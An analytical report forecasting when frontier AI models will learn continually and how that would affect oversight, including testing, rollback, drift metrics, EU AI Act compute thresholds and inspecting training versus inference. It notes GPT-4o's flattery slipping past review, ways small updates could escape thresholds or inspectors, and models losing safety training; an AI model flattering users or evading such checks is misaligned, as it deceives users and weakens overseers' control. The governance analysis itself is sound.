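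AI tools will also improve ordinary accelerators and their software, which have far more engineers and users to benefit from each improvement. Faster research may therefore bring forward the dates for the shared-update and individual-update questions by more than the date for the new-hardware question. It seems fair to shorten the lags by a third to a half for neuromorphic chips and by somewhat less for analog ones. A larger cut would be justified if a memory material went from a laboratory paper to qualified mass production in under five years for the first time.

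## Combining the evidence into a forecast

Several well-known people in AI have given dates for when models will learn continually, ranging from 2026 to about 2035. They had different achievements in mind, so averaging their dates can't answer the shared-update, individual-update or new-hardware question. A forecaster has to match each date to the kind of learning it describes before using it.

### What the experts were predicting

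Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the earliest date. On the podcast No Priors in December 2025, he predicted that continual learning would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The prediction, as quoted in Transformer, includes no test for whether the problem has been solved and does not specify whether a model's weights would have to change.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, set a much more demanding test in a June 2025 essay. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI will be able to learn on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. His example is an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models and found that they didn't get better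 with feedback.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied under the essay that he put the probability at 50 per cent by the end of 2028. He expected AI systems to match the best human programmers in early 2028, and research to speed up so much afterwards that ideas otherwise due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

In a 2026 update, his group, the AI Futures Project, gives his estimates for the first step. He estimates that AI now makes programmers at leading laboratories twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mean AI could replace the programmers. The speed-up minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which is log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That would take 21 months, until spring 2028, so his date for online learning still fits his date for programming.

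How much AI already speeds up AI research is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. But in February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that coding models sped up overall progress by perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, so the smaller figure is the better starting point, though it will be out of date by now.

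Amodei also answered Patel's question about the video editor, which makes this the clearest of the disagreements. His 50/50 hunch was one to three years, and he was at least 95 per cent sure it would happen within ten. But he described an AI that would read the old interviews, study the history of edits and talk to the staff, all of which a model with fixed weights could do. He separately saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and the first idea he listed was a longer context window.

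In *AGI is still a decade away*, his October 2025 conversation with Patel, Karpathy estimated that it would take ten years to fix everything that stops an AI agent from working like an employee or an intern, including missing intelligence, poor computer use and the lack of continual learning. The estimate is often quoted as if it were for continual learning alone. When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said it was based on intuition from about 15 years in the field.

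Others expect notes and context to be enough. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in 2025 that continual learning is a systems problem. He expected better handling of a user's information in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that written skills and context would clearly prove good enough within the year.

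| Who | Prediction | Date | Level of online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas, 2025 | Continual learning solved satisfactorily | 2026 | Unspecified |
| Lambert, 2025 | Better context, then rapid adaptation | 2026, then 2027 | External memory |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Weight updates every week, then every day | Early 2027 | Shared updates |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Flexible online learning | 50% by end of 2028 | Shared updates, then something better |
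| Amodei, 2026 | A video editor as good as a human one | 50% within one to three years | Any, perhaps only context |
| Patel, 2025 | The same video editor | 50% by 2032 | Any, though he doubts notes will do |
| Karpathy, 2025 | Agents that can work as employees | About 2035 | Any, as one of several requirements |

Only one row closely matches a test question. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, matches the shared-update question almost exactly. In Kokotajlo's summary of it, the leading company adds a fine-tuning run every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. Nobody in the table gave a date for private weights with limited energy use, or for learning on new hardware.

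### Scoring the dates that have passed

By early December 2026, the year Douglas had predicted for a solution was nearly over. He was wrong if "solved" means that leading products learn by changing their weights, but arguably right if keeping good notes counts. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, reported in November that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code takes notes on their preferences, both of which are forms of external memory. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms have adopted Agent Skills, a shared format for written know-how, since December 2025. Because Douglas's prediction can be scored either way, it should have little influence on a forecast.

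The same evidence makes the first half of Lambert's prediction look right. The harder half, adaptation that feels rapid, is due in 2027.

Patel also predicted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the laboratories would release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and that human-level learning would take another five to ten years. Cursor's five-hour loop, released in March, is the kind of partial progress he meant. But Cursor called it real-time RL and was still an independent company, so that part of the prediction was about half right.

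In the *AI 2027* scenario, daily model updates begin about 21 months after publication, a date that hasn't arrived yet. Its writers have objected, in a comment thread on the AI Futures Project blog, to readers who treat the scenario as a promise of continual learning by the end of 2025. In a 2026 update, they estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, daily updates would begin 23 to 30 months after publication, between March and October 2027.

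One missed date is also weak evidence that forecasts in general run too early. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes how a forecaster found that her January prediction of the length of software tasks AI could complete in 2026 looked too conservative by March. Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both earlier and later. His median for AI that can replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

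### A survey with seven answers

A 2026 survey asked AI safety researchers how likely it was that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years. Five of the seven who answered put the probability under 50 per cent, including three who put it under 30. Four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would be a continual learner. Answers to each of the three forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points.

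Seven respondents are too few to establish what the field believes. Even if they had been a random sample, which they were not, five out of seven would be compatible with anywhere from about 36 to 92 per cent of researchers holding that view. The organisers called it a low-effort survey.

The comments are more useful than the totals. One respondent answered 40 per cent, but would have said 65 if "widespread" had included working prototypes, even those whose wider use was held back by cost, reliability or security. Two others thought the survey's definition excluded a model that writes skills for itself. Another suggested that laboratories hadn't built such agents because a company doesn't know what its users will write, so it can't control what the model becomes.

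### Three conditions for each question

One way to forecast the test questions is to multiply three probabilities: that online learning works technically, that it is worth its cost to the provider if it works, and that the provider judges it safe to ship if the first two conditions hold. The product is the chance that all three hold. The probabilities below are illustrative judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections. Readers who interpret that evidence differently can use the same method with their own numbers.

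#### Daily shared updates by the end of 2029

The technical condition has an estimated 90 per cent chance of being met, because Cursor's five-hour loop already works for programming and replay can limit forgetting. The remaining 10 per cent is the chance that the method fails outside programming, where users' reactions are a worse guide to quality.

Online learning has an estimated 70 per cent chance of being worth its cost. Its energy use would be small, a few per cent of a large provider's compute, so the doubt is about the benefit. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel argued that a laboratory whose model learns from its users will pull ahead, because better models attract harder work and more useful feedback. He expects laboratories to subsidise customers who let the model train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best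 models from those who refuse. His December essay contains a good counterargument. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job, but the millionth would learn little that the others had not, and earlier advantages of this kind, such as data from chat users, did little to reduce competition. A laboratory might also get most of the benefit from weekly updates, which wouldn't count as online learning here.

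The estimated probability that online learning will be judged safe to ship is 50 per cent. The main worry is the lack of time for review, since the GPT-4o update went wrong even after a full review. Laboratories sometimes give up useful training methods for safety reasons. In October 2026, according to the AI Forecast Ledger, OpenAI stopped training its frontier models on the live internet, citing "significant risks". That decision concerned what a model can reach while it trains, so it is only indirect evidence about learning from users.

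On the other hand, only one of five laboratories needs to judge daily updates safe, and the least cautious will probably do so first. If each had an independent 13 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.87⁵, or 50 per cent. But the chances aren't independent, since a bad accident or a new law would affect all five, so a 50 per cent estimate implies something closer to 20 per cent for each.

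Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 32 per cent. If there is an 80 per cent chance that outsiders could confirm that this had happened, the probability that the question resolves yes by that date falls to about 25 per cent.

The AI Futures Project's current forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its view of when daily updates could start is therefore comparable with the 90 per cent figure, but it doesn't help to estimate the 50 per cent figure.

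#### Individual updates by the end of 2029

Multiplying separate probability estimates for each condition would understate the chance that all of them are met, because the conditions all depend on the pace of AI research. If research speeds up a great deal, learning methods will improve, each lesson will need fewer passes, and automated testing will get better, all at once.

| Condition | Fast research | Slow research | Average |
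|---|---|---|---|
| Technically works | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Worth its cost | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Judged safe to ship | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| All three | 25% | 1% | 13% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 7.5 per cent, which is too low. The correct figure is 13 per cent, the average of the bottom row, because the successes are concentrated in the fast case. Estimating each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones hold gives 60, 33 and 67 per cent, which multiply to 13 per cent. When any one of several events would be enough, as with the five laboratories, ignoring the dependence between them makes the result too high.

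The 60 per cent reflects experiments in which small models learned something from weight updates, but usually less than they learned from having past attempts in their context. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Patel's 2025 essay, is more optimistic. He thinks simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning could already handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody has turned it into an easy feature. He thinks models still trail humans in checking their own work reliably and in learning a lot from each example, and he sees both as differences of degree.

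Energy use is the hardest condition to meet because the service can use at most twice the energy of inference while competing with notes. Patel estimates that a large model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 texts at once, so one person with a full private copy might use over 100 times as much compute, about double the penalty measured on smaller models. The first service to qualify will therefore probably use adapters or serve organisations with heavy traffic.

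Start-ups are already trying to build AI that keeps learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders say they want to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that it knows the company as an employee of several years would. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* advertises company-owned AIs that learn from every task and correction, and announces $110 million in funding. Noeri says its AIs also refine their own skills and tools, so some of the improvement may happen without changing the weights. Neither company is a leading laboratory, but SpaceX's purchase of Cursor showed how quickly a leading laboratory can acquire a start-up's method.

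#### Learning on new hardware by the end of 2036

The chance that energy-efficient online learning will be practical for frontier AI by 2029 is well under 1 per cent, so this forecast uses 2036 instead. Nobody has trained a billion-weight language model on neuromorphic or analog chips. If AI assistance cuts the usual 13-year lag between such a demonstration and volume production to seven years, the demonstration would have to happen by about 2029 for the technology to be practical by 2036. If a demonstration by then has a 25 per cent chance, and a third of such demonstrations would lead to a near-frontier model with a tenfold energy saving, the chance of meeting the technical condition is about 8 per cent.

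The chance that the method would be worth its cost is estimated at 50 per cent, since somebody would have to pay for thousands of unproven chips while ordinary accelerators keep improving. The safety condition is estimated at 95 per cent because a measured laboratory run would be enough. Multiplying the probabilities for all the conditions gives about 4 per cent, and there is perhaps an even chance that energy-efficient online learning will never become practical for frontier AI.

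Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed are aiming far beyond the test. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they set a target of a mind with a trillion parameters (weights) that keeps learning on 20 watts. Eight of Intel's Hala Point systems could hold a trillion very coarse weights, without learning, but would draw up to 20,800 watts, about a thousand times as much. If energy efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 20 years.

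### How the estimates change over time

The same method gives estimates for other dates. Each row multiplies across.

| Question | By end of | Works | Worth its cost | Judged safe | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared updates | 2027 | 85% | 35% | 25% | 7% |
| | 2029 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 32% |
| | 2032 | 95% | 80% | 65% | 49% |
| | 2036 | 97% | 85% | 70% | 58% |
| Individual updates | 2027 | 35% | 15% | 40% | 2% |
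| | 2029 | 60% | 33% | 67% | 13% |
| | 2032 | 75% | 45% | 75% | 25% |
| | 2036 | 85% | 55% | 80% | 37% |
| New hardware | 2032 | 3% | 40% | 95% | 1% |
| | 2036 | 8% | 50% | 95% | 4% |

On these numbers, daily shared updates become more likely than not in about 2033, while affordable individual updates are still unlikely in 2036. The probability of shared updates rises from 7 to 32 per cent in two years because laboratories have time to build faster tests and see whether other laboratories' daily updates cause problems.

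Making a condition certain can't raise the result much if its probability is already near 100 per cent. The next table shows the result when each condition in turn is certain and the other two are unchanged.

| Question | Base estimate | If it certainly works | If it is certainly worth its cost | If it is certainly judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared updates by 2029 | 32% | 35% | 45% | 63% |
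| Individual updates by 2029 | 13% | 22% | 40% | 20% |
| New hardware by 2036 | 4% | 48% | 8% | 4% |

Safety matters most for shared updates, cost for individual ones, and basic feasibility for new hardware, so news about one of the three should have little effect on the forecasts for the other two. If a serious incident lowered the safety estimate for shared updates from 50 to 25 per cent, their forecast would halve to 16 per cent. A method that learned reliably in a single pass could double the cost estimate for individual updates from a third to two-thirds, which would double their forecast to 27 per cent. A chip that used a tenth of the energy for all computation would do little to raise the forecast for either kind of update.

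The estimate should also fall as time passes without the event. If 2027 ends with no daily shared updates, the 7 per cent probability assigned to that period no longer counts, and the chance for the two remaining years becomes (32 − 7) ÷ (100 − 7), or about 27 per cent. Keeping the estimate at 32 per cent would require favourable new evidence.

### Signs to watch for

The signs that would change a condition directly should move an estimate most. If several signs have a common cause, such as a new learning method that improves both Cursor's loop and a start-up's product, they should count as one piece of evidence.

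| Sign | Question | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A top-five laboratory documents a weekly schedule for updating its flagship's weights from use | Shared | Up |
| xAI trains its main Grok model with Cursor's five-hour loop | Shared | Up strongly |
| A laboratory publishes safety tests that finish within hours and catch a fault like GPT-4o's flattery | Shared, individual | Up strongly |
| A laboratory offers discounts to companies that let the model train on their sessions | Shared | Up |
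| A frequently updated model causes serious harm, or a law requires full re-testing of every new version | Shared, individual | Down strongly |
| Other laboratories follow OpenAI in ending training on the live internet | Shared | Down slightly |
| A private adapter beats well-written notes on new tasks, using a model near the frontier | Individual | Up strongly |
| A method teaches a model new facts in one pass without damaging its other abilities | Individual | Up strongly |
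| A leading laboratory buys a company like Engram or Noeri | Individual | Up |
| An inference chip adds memory set aside for gradients | Individual | Up |
| The price of cached reading falls much faster than the price of training | Individual | Down |
| Providers move flagship models onto chips with the weights built in | Shared, individual | Down |
| A local learning rule trains a billion-weight language model to within a few per cent of backpropagation's loss | New hardware | Up strongly |
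| A neuromorphic or analog system trains a billion-weight language model on the chips themselves | New hardware | Up strongly |
| Ordinary accelerators improve by more than 40 per cent a year | New hardware | Down |
| A neuromorphic or analog chip saves energy running a model with fixed weights | New hardware | No change |
| A company gives the name "continual learning" to a feature that saves notes | None | No change |

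## What each outcome means for oversight

The forecast leaves all three questions open, so people who test, regulate or monitor AI have to prepare for more than one outcome. Most of their current tools depend on a model's weights staying the same between releases.

### What overseers get from fixed weights

A released model has benchmark reports, red-team reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to its exact weights. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that losing this certification is a bigger obstacle to updating a deployed model than computing time.

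A saved checkpoint also lets a developer undo a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. After an accident, an investigator can run the same weights again to see whether the behaviour recurs.

Fixed weights also make training easier to measure and locate, because a large model's main training run happens before release, in data centres that a government can find. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train counts as a systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that California's SB 53 also uses computing power to decide which models it covers.

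*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this approach model-level governance. It works if training largely determines what a model can do and the developer can find and limit dangerous abilities before release.

### If weights stay fixed

If laboratories keep releasing fixed models, careful testing of each release will remain useful. But a fixed model can still behave differently from one month to the next because of what it reads, as Gemini did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. An evaluator who tests an agent with an empty memory may therefore learn little about how it will behave after it has taken notes for six months, so the evaluator should also test it with a realistic memory.

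*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language models, recommends managing an agent's memory like any other sensitive database. The operator decides what the agent may write there, which tasks may read it and when entries expire, and records where each entry came from. The operator also has to check that deletion works and that outsiders can't extract the contents, as researchers have done with some agents. Because memory entries are easy to correct, *RADE* suggests putting new information there first and updating the model's weights only with information that proves stable.

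Better software around a model can also raise its abilities after testing, so a test of fixed weights is repeatable but doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that uses more computation on each question and brought Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, level with much larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

### If shared updates become frequent

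A laboratory that updates its flagship model every day needs to run regression tests and a trial with a small share of users before each release, keep good records, and be able to restore an earlier version. These checks can take longer than a day. If each new version spent three days with 1 per cent of users, three versions would be on trial at any time and one would finish its trial every day. The public version would then include training data only a few days old, which is still recent enough for the shared-update question.

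Each version starts from the one before, so if a version fails at the end of its trial, the laboratory has to discard the later ones as well. If one update in 50 fails like this, the laboratory loses about three days of learning in every 50, or 6 per cent, which seems acceptable. A fault that takes three weeks to show would be much worse, because it would pass the trial and be in about 20 later versions before anyone noticed.

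Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

drift = share of test requests on which the new version chooses a different kind of outcome

Outcomes include answering, declining, passing the request to a person and authorising an action. If 50 of 10,000 test requests switch outcome, the drift is 0.5 per cent, and an engineer can look at those 50. But comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow change. Thirty updates with a drift of 0.5 per cent each could change the outcome of up to 15 per cent of requests, so the laboratory should also compare every version with a fixed reference. As Abbas and colleagues point out, the measure also does not detect changes in what an answer contains. GPT-4o's flattery would probably have produced a drift close to zero, because the model was still answering the same questions.

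A company that trains trillion-weight models could easily store every daily version. Each checkpoint takes 2 terabytes, so a year of them would take 730 terabytes. With each version, the laboratory should keep a description of the data, the rewards and the test results, so that somebody can later work out which update caused a fault. Outside evaluators would need these copies too. If an evaluation takes a month, about 30 newer versions will have replaced the tested one by the time the report appears, and the evaluator will have to measure how much the current version differs from it.

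Some companies already run systems that learn in use. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a conference paper that argues for continual learning after deployment, describes one that Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with passengers. Before releasing it everywhere, Lyft tested it with switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new methods in live use. It earned more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, has completed a full cycle of release and data collection in as little as 1.5 to 2 hours. After this training, it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often. Both systems do one narrow job where a bad decision usually wastes a few minutes, so they are better evidence that this kind of testing and release is workable than that it would catch a general model's subtler faults.

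Liu and colleagues offer a way to keep an updated model linked to the certified version, using the rounding in four-bit weights. Suppose a format can store 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 but nothing in between. Any weight from about 0.3 to 0.5 rounds to 0.4, so training can move a stored 0.4 to 0.46 and rounding will still give back the original value. The developer keeps these small shifts in a separate file, and removing it restores the released model exactly.

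This method taught published four-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts. Liu and colleagues then taught an 8-billion-weight model six tasks in a row, replaying old material and re-rounding the weights into a new released version after every second task. The model kept at least 92.8 per cent of what it had first learned on each earlier task, but new tasks became harder to learn. In one run, its score on a newly taught task fell from 0.76 for the first task to 0.38 for the last.

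This method makes rollback exact and lets an auditor see how far each weight has moved. But Liu and colleagues say that the updated model is a different function from the released one, and they don't claim that the original tests still apply to it. A laboratory would still have to test each update's behaviour.

### When the law treats a changed model as new

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include all frontier language models, and for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run and includes everything its provider does to it afterwards. A laboratory could therefore update its flagship model every day for a year, and it would legally remain the same model.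 The laboratory would have to keep the documentation current and, if the model counted as a systemic risk, assess its risks continuously, with more thorough checks at intervals and before important decisions. The guidelines don't require a complete new assessment for every version.

A company that significantly changes another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission's rough test for a significant change is whether it used more than a third of the computing operations that trained the original. The company's duties then cover only its own changes and training data, unless the original counts as a systemic risk, in which case the company also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models. When a customer tunes a model through a provider's online service, the Commission may look at who controls the weights to decide which of them made the change.

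According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

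High-risk systems have a stricter rule. According to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes from continued learning are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment. The online text predates the 2026 amendments called the Digital Omnibus, so some details may have changed. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

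Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that online learning can qualify for this exception only while it stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. Those limits are easy to state for a narrow system but hard for one built on a frontier model. In Schnurr's example, the vendor of a hiring tool replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and it isn't clear whether that counts as a substantial modification. With daily shared updates, the vendor would face this question every day about changes it hadn't made and might not know about.

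An approved change to one system can also make others perform worse. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery, and two others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and monitor patients afterwards. An update that follows a plan declared in advance makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The other two may then perform worse because they were tested with the old estimates.

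The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses plans of this kind for medical devices. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for AI software covers changes that every device receives and changes that differ between hospitals or patients, which resemble shared and individual updates. The approach suits a device with one purpose and a measurable error rate, but nobody has shown how to write such a plan for a general-purpose model.

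### How long daily updates take to reach the European threshold

Suppose a company takes an open model like Kimi-K2.6, which uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and trains it on 10 billion tokens of users' work every day. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so one day's update takes

6 × 32 billion × 10 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations.

Suppose also that the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At 10 billion tokens a day, the company reaches a third of those operations after 500 days, when it has trained on 5 trillion tokens. The company only has to compare tokens, because the number of weights affects the original training and the updates equally.

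If the company doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model that counts as a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one that doesn't. The table shows how much this substitution matters. Its last column could describe ten passes over the same 10 billion tokens.

| What the company knows about the original | Threshold (operations) | Days at 10 billion tokens a day | Days at 100 billion tokens a day |
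|---|---|---|---|
| It took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 9.6 × 10²³ | 500 | 50 |
| It took 10²⁶ operations | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 17,361 (48 years) | 1,736 |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,736 | 174 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 17 | 2 |

The same daily updates could reach the threshold in under three weeks or take almost half a century. Counting all trillion weights instead of the 32 billion active ones would make each update look 31 times larger and cut the 1,736 days in the third row to 56. The Commission's simple formula applies only to models that use all their weights on every token, so a company with a mixture-of-experts model should count the operations it performs.

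The table also assumes that the updates add up. The guidelines refer to the computation used for "the modification" and don't specify whether 500 small modifications count as one. If each day's update counted separately, no company in the table's first three rows would come close to the threshold. If the updates do add up, the total would presumably reset to zero whenever a company moved to a new base model, which might be every six months.

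A laboratory updating its own model never meets the one-third test, but its updates can still take the model past 10²⁵ operations. The Commission expects providers to track their computation throughout a model's life and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will pass that threshold. A model that started at 8 × 10²⁴ operations and used 1.9 × 10²² a day would pass it after about 15 weeks.

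Learning from users makes training computation even harder to count. The Commission's count includes the computation used to generate a model's private synthetic training data, even the examples that the developer discarded. When a coding model learns from its own sessions, it generated much of that data while serving customers. The guidelines are unclear on whether a company that trained on one session in a hundred would have to count all of them. If it did, generating all the sessions would take about 33 times as many operations as training on the selected ones.

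### If individual updates become cheap on small devices

If a provider trains and stores each customer's private weights on its own servers, one company can still inspect any copy. It can't test them all, but it can test a sample. If it tests 300 copies chosen at random from a million and finds none with a particular fault, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the copies have it. This is because, if 1 per cent did have the fault, a random sample of 300 would include no faulty copies only about 5 per cent of the time. Almost 10,000 copies could still be faulty, and inspecting customers' private models raises privacy concerns.

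If the learning happens on people's own computers, even sampling becomes difficult. By the earlier estimate, training an 8-billion-weight model on 100,000 tokens in ten passes uses about 26 watt-hours on a data-centre chip. A home computer might use several times as much, but that is still very little energy, and people monitoring data centres would not notice it.

It wouldn't trigger compute thresholds either. Training an adapter this way would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a day, so reaching even the lowest threshold in the table would take around 2,800 years. A million people doing the same would together pass it in just over a day, but no single person or company would have passed it.

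The Commission based its threshold on the expectation that a small amount of training makes a small difference, which may be wrong. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. Wilf-Townsend imagines a model in a drug company or university laboratory slowly acquiring dangerous knowledge from ordinary work, long after an audit found it safe. Users could also gradually weaken a developer's safeguards, by accident or on purpose.

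Responsibility for harm would also be harder to assign. In another of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer builds a model that doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent's use caused the problem, but the agent knows the least about how to prevent it. The laboratories that understand models best now also control how they turn out, and learning on devices would give some of that control to people who can't run a safety test.

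Regulators could respond by controlling how developers let their models learn, which is one of the options Wilf-Townsend lists. A device could, for example, accept only adapters below a certain size, or limit how far each weight may move. Liu and colleagues' method sets such a limit before training starts. But they found that when an update had already ruined a model, pushing its weights back inside the limits didn't repair it. The model's perplexity was about 2 million, so it could no longer predict text. Limiting the size of a change doesn't guarantee good behaviour, so the developer would have to test the worst adapters the limit allows.

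### Telling training from inference

Some proposals for international agreements would stop laboratories from training more powerful models but let them keep running the ones they have. Inspectors would then need to establish whether a data center is being used to train models or only to serve users. Today the two look fairly different, because a large training run needs much more memory and much more traffic between chips.

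Online learning blurs the differences between training and inference. Reinforcement learning consists largely of text generation, evolution strategies need no backward pass, and test-time training changes weights while the model reads. Neuromorphic and analog designers hope to build chips that learn in place, which would leave no separate training hardware to look for. An agreement would therefore have to define training by its effect on the weights and set a limit on how much they may change. Banning any change would forbid an adapter that learns a company's writing style. If the agreement banned only large changes, it would need a way to track small changes that add up to a large one.

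Small updates can add up quickly. In the earlier estimate, a daily update that trained on 10 billion tokens in ten passes took under 0.3 per cent of a large provider's computation. Over a year, these updates would train on 36.5 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which is more than twice the 15 trillion in the example of an original training run. Ten passes over chat logs would teach a model much less than the same amount of fresh, varied text, so the result wouldn't be equivalent to two new models. But an inspector who estimated only what share of a data centre's work was training could easily overlook these updates.

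Fixed weights would allow a much simpler check. An inspector could compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does, and compare it at the next visit. If the agreement allowed daily updates, legitimate updates would change the fingerprint every day, and the inspector would have to examine what each one had done. The check would also have to cover the weights that the chips actually use. With Liu and colleagues' method, the released file would keep the same fingerprint while the model kept learning from the separate one.

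### Whether fixed models are safer

People can test a fixed model thoroughly, list its faults and know that the list still applies next month. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge this argument but reject it. They point out that after a model's release, its own actions change its surroundings, conditions change for other reasons, people's goals change, and situations arise that its training didn't cover. A fixed model then either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. An update can also bring a model into line with a new safety rule without a complete retraining.

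The staleness argument works well for systems like Lyft's, where demand can shift within hours and each ride gives a clear result. It is weaker for a general language model, which can look up new facts with a search tool or read them in its notes. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems whose operators can trust the feedback signal, and OpenAI (with GPT-4o) and Cursor could not always trust theirs.

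How hard a fixed model is to correct depends on who holds its weights. A laboratory that serves its own model can add a filter within hours and replace the weights within days. It can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded, and a model built into a chip's wiring lasts as long as the chip. Goemans and colleagues worry that a model able to learn corrections can also lose its safety training, through malicious data or by accident.

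Behdin and colleagues also accept that periodic retraining is a legitimate form of continual learning. They mainly object that people, rather than the system itself, decide when it happens. Most current safeguards for frontier models depend on that human decision. Staleness is a reason to update more often than every few months, but no one has shown that a general model updated daily would be safer than one updated every two weeks, with time for people to review each version.
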